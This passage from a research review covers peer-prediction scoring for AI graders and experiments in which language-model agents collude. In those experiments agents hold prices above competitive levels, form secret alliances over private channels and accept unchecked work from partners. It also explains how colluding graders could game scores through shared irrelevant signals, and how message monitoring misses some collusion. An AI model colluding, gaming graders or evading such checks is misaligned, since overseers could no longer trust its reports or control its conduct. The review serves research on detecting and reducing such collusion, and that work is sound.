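In the example, two honest graders agree about the same program 63% of the time. Each reports "pass" for 45% of programs and "fail" for 55%, so their reports on two different programs would match 50.5% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.125. If both always report "pass", their reports always match, whether on the same program or different ones, so their score is 0.

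Another method, which *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes, uses the determinant of the table of joint reports. For two honest graders, the table is:

| | Second reports pass | Second reports fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First reports pass** | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| **First reports fail** | 18.5% | 36.5% |

Its determinant is 0.265 × 0.365 − 0.185² = 0.0625. If a grader distorts its reports, the determinant is multiplied by

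chance of reporting "pass" after finding no fault − chance of reporting "pass" after finding a fault.

This factor is 1 for an honest grader and 0 for one that always gives the same report. It always lies between −1 and 1, so a grader cannot increase the determinant's absolute value by distorting its reports, whatever its partner does. The organiser can use this with only four shared tasks by splitting them into two groups, calculating a determinant from the counts in each group, and paying the product of the two determinants.

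A grader that always reports the opposite of what it finds has a factor of −1 in both groups, so it earns as much as an honest one. So the organiser needs another way to tell which reports mean "pass".

### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Both multi-task methods assume that graders can base their reports only on their own inspections. Suppose two graders instead report "pass" whenever a program has an even number of lines, which is true of half the programs.

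| Graders' behaviour | Agreement score | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest inspection | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Always "pass" | 0 | 0 |
| "Pass" if the number of lines is even | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without inspecting anything, the colluders get four times the honest agreement score and four times the determinant. They could coordinate on any feature both can see, such as length or formatting. Copies of one model may share such a signal without arranging it, if they all prefer answers that resemble their own.

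*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem affects every method that uses only the graders' reports and doesn't rely on advance knowledge of how honest reports are distributed. Suppose graders would report either of two patterns of signals honestly in equilibrium, and the first pays at least as much as the second. If an irrelevant feature follows the first pattern and the quality of the work follows the second, graders earn at least as much by reporting the irrelevant feature, because payment depends only on the reports. If inspecting the work also takes effort, honest graders are strictly worse off.

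An organiser who knows which irrelevant signal graders might use can correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) considers workers who copy a language model's labels. The organiser also generates labels with a language model, then measures how much the workers agree beyond what those labels explain. In the example, the organiser would score graders separately on programs with even and odd numbers of lines. The colluders always give the same report within each group, so their score falls to 0, while honest graders still score 0.125. But the colluders can switch to a feature that the organiser hasn't considered.

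### Occasional checks against a trusted grade

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend comparing a random sample of reports with a trusted grade and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose an honest inspection costs a grader *c* in effort, and when the organiser checks, it earns *g* more on average than the best report without an inspection. Honesty is then the best response if

chance of a check ≥ *c*/*g*.

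For example, if *c* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5, the organiser has to check 10% of reports. A grader's payment doesn't depend on its partner's report, so the graders can't raise each other's pay by coordinating.

Gao and colleagues found that, under natural conditions, using peer prediction for the unchecked reports doesn't reduce the checks needed. Their result covers the existing methods that don't need advance knowledge of the reports. If all the graders are coordinating, peer prediction gives each one a reason to continue, and the checks have to outweigh that reason. If unchecked reports earn a fixed payment instead, the checks only have to outweigh the effort of grading.

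Developers can use this method when a trusted person or program can grade some of the work, as teaching assistants do for student essays. It can't replace peer prediction for work that no trusted person or program can grade, which is where AI developers most need an alternative.

### How people respond to peer prediction

In 2014 Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction on almost 2,000 people recruited online. Each player received either M&M's or a gummy bear from a house of unknown type, then claimed to have received one or the other. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims.

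| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The payments in the grading example | 0.91 | About 46% of games ended with everyone always claiming M&M's, and 5% with everyone honest |
| 1.50 for matching another player, 0.10 otherwise | 0.98 | 36% ended with everyone always claiming gummy bears, and under 4% with everyone honest |
| Everyone making the same claim is not an equilibrium | 0.90 | No game ended with everyone honest |
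| Everyone making the same claim pays only 0.15 | 0.50 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Fixed payment of 0.90, playing alone | 0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

The third and fourth rules discouraged identical claims but didn't make the players honest. Many players seem to have tried different claims because the payments gave them a reason to look for a better strategy.

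The experiment probably understates how useful peer prediction could be for real grading. Honesty took no effort, since players only had to name their sweet, whereas a grader on a fixed payment may not bother to inspect the work. The same players also stayed together throughout a game, which made coordination easier. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the players saw the payments but were not told that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real organiser would have good reason to explain.

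Gao and colleagues also describe a more favourable study, in which psychologists answered an anonymous survey about questionable research practices. The group surveyed with a related payment method, the Bayesian truth serum, admitted to such practices more often than a control group did.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant receives

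log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

For example, if its answer raises the estimate from 1% to 4%, it scores log 4, or about 1.39. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it further, using peer-prediction scores to pick better and worse answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

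In other tests, ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself. A helpful answer then improves its predictions a lot, and a misleading one does them more damage.

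The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and almost zero in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover participants that deceive independently, but not groups that collude. In one test with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

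These tests probably understate the danger from collusion, because the deceptive participants were only told to mislead and didn't coordinate. Suppose two participants put the same random 20-digit number in their answers. The expert would assign that number a tiny probability in advance, but may assign it a high probability in one answer after seeing it in the other. This could raise each participant's score by as much as 20 × log 10, or about 46, whether or not their answers are true.

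*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant method instead. Three models, each with about seven billion parameters, grade another model's answers and adjust their grading over ten rounds according to their scores. The table compares the accuracy of their final majority vote with that of the best of four other methods.

| Test | Best other method | Determinant method |
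|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU, many academic subjects | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The improvement on ARC-Challenge and MMLU is substantial, but the result on GPQA is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, but only if the tasks are alike, each grader uses the same strategy on all of them, and the graders' errors are independent given the true answer. They argue that their graders are independent because they run separately, but separate models can still make the same mistakes. Their proof that learning leads to honesty also assumes that the graders start close to honest and stay there. The experiment therefore shows that graders that already try to answer correctly can improve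 each other. It does not show that the payments would stop graders from finding a way to collude.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one worker. The worker attempts the same task several times, and a critic compares those attempts with attempts at new tasks. If attempts resemble each other only when the task is the same, they must contain information about the task. But that information could still be irrelevant to quality, as it would be if a grader consistently reported whether a program had an even number of lines.

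### Scoring agents by what they should believe

Bergemann and colleagues, whose coupled rewards used the difference between two agents' actions, also propose scoring agents by their reports about themselves. Each agent has a type, which covers what it knows, what it can do and what it wants. The designer knows what every type would believe about the other agent's type. An agent reports its type and receives a score for how well that type's beliefs predict the other agent's report:

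score = 2 × (probability given to the other agent's report) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities).

An agent's expected score is highest when the reported type has the same beliefs as the agent.

For example, suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, both agents see a high signal, H. If it is bad, one agent sees H and the other sees a low signal, L. The human wants both to act if the plan is good and neither to act if it is bad, but each agent always prefers to act. An agent that sees H believes with probability 2/3 that the other saw H as well, while one that sees L is certain of it. The scores are:

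| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees H expects 5/9 for reporting H and 1/3 for reporting L. An agent that sees L expects 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. Honesty adds 2/9 in both cases. The designer can multiply the scores until this advantage outweighs anything the agent could gain by lying, then subtract from the reward whatever the agent gains from the action itself. An unlimited penalty for any other action ensures that the agents obey. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with at least two agents, this method can implement any plan the agents are able to carry out.

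They present the method as a benchmark because its assumptions are demanding. The designer has to know what each possible type believes about the others, which nobody can currently determine from a trained model. Different types must also have different beliefs, because the score can't distinguish a well-meaning agent from a harmful one if both expect the same reports from their partner. The rewards must also be unlimited in size, but training programs often cap them to keep learning stable. Qiu and colleagues' method requires the designer to know less, because the expert supplies the probabilities.

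The proof also covers only one agent lying at a time. If both agents always report H, each scores 7/9, versus an average of 2/3 when both are honest. They then always act, which is wrong half the time. Multiplying the scores also increases their gain from colluding. Either agent could do better by breaking the agreement, since reporting L when the other reports H scores 1. Independent agents might therefore break it, but an owner who collects both rewards would want them to keep it, because their total is highest when both report H.

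## Do language-model agents collude in competitions, and what has reduced it?

Language-model agents have colluded in pricing experiments, in games and when checking each other's work, sometimes without being told to. The experiments define collusion differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. Changing the payoffs or the game has generally reduced collusion more than written warnings have, but agents that already collude can continue after the reward that caused it is gone.

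### Prices above the competitive level

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. The products differed slightly, so the firm with the higher price lost many of its customers but not all. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. It had to maximise long-run profit without knowing the demand formula or sending messages to its rival.

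Fish and colleagues count prices as collusive if they are above the equilibrium of a single round, whether or not the agents have an agreement. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with another model and calculated this competitive price as about 1.47, for a product that costs 1 to make. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit, is about 1.93. The demand formula then gives these profits per period:

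| Prices | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First firm charges 1.66, second charges 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price gains 7.5 once. If its rival then charges the competitive price forever, the firm that undercut loses 11.4 in every later period. The monopoly price can therefore hold if the discount factor is above about 0.4.

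Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The "profit prompt" told agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price with the undercutting prompt was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, total profits came close to the monopoly level. The newer GPT-5.2 set an average price of 1.79 with the profit prompt.

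A high price doesn't prove collusion, because an agent might have failed to find its best response. Fish and colleagues therefore examined the agents' notes, which often mentioned avoiding a price war. When they reset runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price. The agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 1, an agent cut its own by only about 0.10 in the next period with the profit prompt, and by about 0.02 with the undercutting prompt. The agents therefore seem to have kept prices high more to avoid a price war than because of actual retaliation.

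The result also depends on the model. Garra's agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, ended above the competitive price in 76% of runs with the profit prompt but in only 29% with the undercutting prompt.

### Secret alliances in games

Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models a private channel and a strategic hint, described as unfair advantages. Ten models accepted both at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Four newer models also accepted the neutrally worded offer.

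Qwen and Claude accepted ordinary analysis and guidance tools, described in equally neutral wording, at most 37% of the time, so they were not just accepting anything worded neutrally.

An alliance also needed the consent of the partner the first agent chose. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but nearly always chose Claude as its partner, and Claude refused, so only 3% of these offers led to an alliance. A player that always refuses can therefore block some alliances, as long as others keep choosing it.

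Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play the bluffing game Liar's Bar. When two of the players could message each other privately, the rate at which they challenged others' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 80% of their messages shared the sender's cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner. The results for the hint are weaker evidence because it included an instruction for partners not to challenge each other.

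In a second game, Cleanup, agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. After two agents formed an alliance, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores barely rose. An index of equality, where 1 means everyone has the same score, was 0.94 without an alliance, 0.67 with the private channel and 0.79 with the hint.

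### Private channels in cooperative work

*Colosseum* studies agents that are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software work or scheduling meetings. It gives two of them a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it, and measures each agent's regret:

regret = most reward the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice − reward it earned.

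*Colosseum* measures the pair's advantage as the outsiders' average regret minus the pair's own. A language model also scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The paper compares the results with those of agents that share only a public channel.

| | Pair's advantage rose | Collusion score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Private channel and an instruction to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

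If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, so 11 out of 19 is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. The channel also gives the pair more opportunity to plan, and *Colosseum* acknowledges that it can't fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy.

Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often made ordinary choices, while others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Across models, higher collusion scores were weakly correlated with slightly smaller advantages. An organiser who reads only the messages will therefore miss some collusion and raise false alarms about some plans that agents don't carry out.

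*Colosseum* also cites METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which in August 2026 investigated how OpenAI agents collaborated in a hacking incident involving the company Hugging Face.

### Warnings and other instructions

The easiest countermeasure is to change the text the agents read. When Zeng and Rudzicz included ethical concerns about the channel in their offer, the larger models accepted it at most 3% of the time, but three of the four small models still did so more than 60% of the time. Anyone trying to recruit an agent to collude would leave such concerns out of the offer.

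Fish and colleagues told agents that profit now is always better than profit later, which amounts to lowering the discount factor and should in theory have reduced collusion. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction, almost the same as the 1.689 without it. The agents' notes also became more likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

Garra added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied simulated firms that choose how much to produce. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that a written rule against collusion was unreliable in that study, but an enforced one worked.

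### Making collusion cost money

Garra also tried a penalty on high prices, based on how courts award damages against cartels:

profit the agent sees = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge).

The chance of detection rises with the market price, and the overcharge builds up while a firm prices above the competitive level. The agents don't know the formula and see only the reduced profit. In another condition, Garra added a third seller that picks prices at random around 1.47. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods, from seven runs per prompt.

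| Condition | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller lowers the competitive price to 1.38, so the last row uses that benchmark.

The penalty took less than 5% of the firms' profits on average in those periods, yet it brought prices close to the competitive level. But the formula requires knowing the competitive and monopoly prices, which a developer can calculate for a simulated game but a regulator usually can't for a real market. Garra also applied the penalty from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would break up existing collusion.

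Penalties have also reduced collusion among agents that learn by trial and error. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues that penalized pricing agents of this kind for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

### Rewarding agents that report collusion

An organiser can also pay colluders to betray each other. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme in which every agent pays a deposit when it joins. A colluder that reports the plan before any damage occurs receives the other colluders' deposits. The organiser checks the report by watching whether the accused agents act as the report predicted. An agent that makes a false report loses a separate deposit.

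Suppose *n* colluders take over all *M* available tasks, each of which brings a profit of *u*. Each colluder then gets *Mu*/*n*. Reporting pays (*n* − 1)*D*, where *D* is the deposit, so it is at least as profitable as colluding if

*D* ≥ *Mu*/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

Collusion between two agents is the hardest to break up, because each can gain only one deposit by reporting the other. The deposit must then be at least *Mu*/2, which is 500 times the profit per task if there are 1,000 tasks.

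Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents choosing from 1,000 tasks, with a deposit of 1,000 and a payment of 100 per task. This deposit meets the condition only if the agents keep 2 or less of each payment as profit. A smaller deposit may be enough in practice, because colluders rarely take every task.

In their main simulations, Liu and colleagues chose in advance which agents would report, so the results show what a report does but not whether an agent would make one. A separate, more useful test measured how often models colluded. Every agent colluded when there was no deposit. With fully deterministic output, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000.

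Anonymity and the reward for reporting both reduced collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, 63% of DeepSeek agents colluded under the full scheme, compared with 85% without anonymity. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's collusion rate from 53% to 67%.

The scheme hides the reporter's identity among all ten agents, but this can't protect a reporter that had only one partner in the collusion. The partner that loses its deposit can identify the reporter, because no other agent could have revealed the plan. The scheme is also weak against agents that share an owner, because a report only moves deposits between that owner's agents, and the owner loses whatever the collusion would have earned.

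### Changing the players or the game

Several experiments change who plays or what the players can do, instead of adding a penalty. Foxabbott and colleagues studied learning agents in games where players can't see everything that is happening, and report theoretical and experimental evidence that three changes to a game reduce collusion.

Garra's random seller had the largest effect on prices of any measure in that experiment. It ignores the other firms' prices, so they can't reward or punish it. But an extra seller also creates ordinary competition. The two agents' prices fell below even the new competitive price of 1.38, so the change did more than remove collusion. A developer could try the same idea in a training format by adding opponents that ignore the other players' signals.

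Mixing different agents is a less reliable way to reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical, patient agents kept prices high, and that differences between agents generally weakened this collusion. But a difference in model size could strengthen it. When a model with 32 billion parameters played one with 14 billion, the larger model held its price high and the smaller one followed.

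Fish and colleagues also paired an agent that had the profit prompt with one that had the undercutting prompt. This reduced the collusion but did not end it. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against another agent with that prompt, and the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more by undercutting it, but both still priced above the competitive level.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

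Cahyono tested whether removing the incentive is enough to stop agents that have already begun to collude. The experiment uses a version of Shi and colleagues' peer-verification game, where a correct verdict earns 10 points. Accepting usually earns points, even though the rule requires a complete log and that log doesn't fit in the messages.

Cahyono let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the pair's history. Cahyono then changed one thing at a time, starting each test from the same 45 histories, 15 for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

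| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
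| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. Once it had started, the agents' memories were enough to keep it going. Removing an incentive can therefore prevent new collusion without stopping collusion that has already begun.

The penalty's small effect does not show that penalties can't break up established collusion. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, the average reward from a verdict without the log is

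accept: 10*p* − 10
reject: 10(1 − *p*).

Rejecting earns only 20(1 − *p*) points more than accepting, or 1 point if the work is correct 95% of the time, so an agent that has learned to accept has little reason to change. When the reward stops, accepting and rejecting earn the same, which still gives the agent no reason to stop accepting. To break an established habit, an organiser may have to make honest play score clearly higher.

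When the reward was off, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With a newcomer from a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

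The agents seem to have accepted summaries as good enough evidence, whoever sent them, and changing partners does little to prevent that. Changing partners should work better when collusion depends on a particular partner returning a favour, as it seems to have done in sumo.

The most reliable fix was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs now fitted in a message and gave one agent in each pair faulty work. Its partner accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, even though the pair had just been colluding. An organiser who finds agents colluding should check whether the format penalises them for following its rules.

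### Human measures without a test on AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents. Experiments have tested only part of each group.

| Human measure | Tested on AI agents | Proposed by Idowu and colleagues without describing a test |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Penalties for high prices or for accepting work without a log | Taking away tools, excluding repeat offenders |
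| Leniency and whistleblowing | Deposits and rewards for reports | Larger rewards for earlier confessions, separate watchdog agents |
| Monitoring and auditing | Auditing a private channel | Random audits |
| Market design | An extra seller, mixed agents | Delayed feedback, changing identities |
| Governance | Replacing a partner, which resembles staff rotation | Independent oversight, staged deployment, emergency shutdown |

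The channel audit comes from *Colosseum*, which found that it significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims.

Some of the proposals may be harder to apply to AI agents than to people. Excluding an agent achieves little if its owner can re-enter a slightly changed version under a new name. Delayed feedback should make it harder for colluders to notice when a partner breaks their agreement, much as playing football matches simultaneously makes it harder for teams to know which result they need. But it also slows learning for honest agents. Agents might also exploit a leniency scheme by colluding and taking turns to report each other.

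The measures can also interfere with each other. Idowu and colleagues point out that restricting communication could make it harder for agents to report collusion. An organiser who uses both a private reporting channel and strict message limits would have to test them together.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing agents. The organiser promises to compensate the first agent to cut its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. Each agent then has a reason to cut first. If retaliation no longer deters anyone, the agents return to competitive prices and the organiser never has to pay. This would address the fear of price wars in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

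### What prompted agents show about trained ones

Most of these experiments prompt language models without training them further, and changing only the wording of the prompt can reverse their choices, as it did with Claude and the private channel. The collusion rates therefore show what a model can do under a particular prompt, but not how often a model with further training would collude.

Prompted agents are still informative, because training starts from a model's existing behaviour and reinforces the parts that earn reward. If two untrained agents already promise not to challenge each other, a format that rewards this can strengthen the habit. A model that refuses at first may also learn to collude if its occasional attempts earn more reward. A low rate of collusion before training therefore does not show that a format is safe.

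Training could also make collusion harder to remove. Wiping the agents' memories worked in Cahyono's experiment because the collusion depended on records of earlier episodes. If training had built the collusion into the model's weights, the model would still collude with an empty memory, and the developer would have to retrain it. But Luo and colleagues' PROVE experiment shows that training can reduce collusion, at least when a program can check the evidence.

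Evidence from simpler trained agents may not carry over to language models. Cahyono notes that pricing programs trained by trial and error stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. The language models in Cahyono's study, however, kept accepting unchecked work with new partners. A language model trained over thousands of games might stop colluding with new partners if it learned a signal that only one partner understands, or continue if it learned a general habit of not competing.

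Cahyono also tried to test persistence in two simulated markets but abandoned the attempt because even new agents did not compete there. High prices after an intervention could have come from either collusion or habit. Fish and colleagues reduced a related problem by first checking that their model could set good prices when it had no rival.

A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one in a game where a pair gains by colluding and the other in a version where it doesn't, and then test both with new partners and empty memories. If only the first copy still colluded, it would have learned to do so from the game's payoffs.
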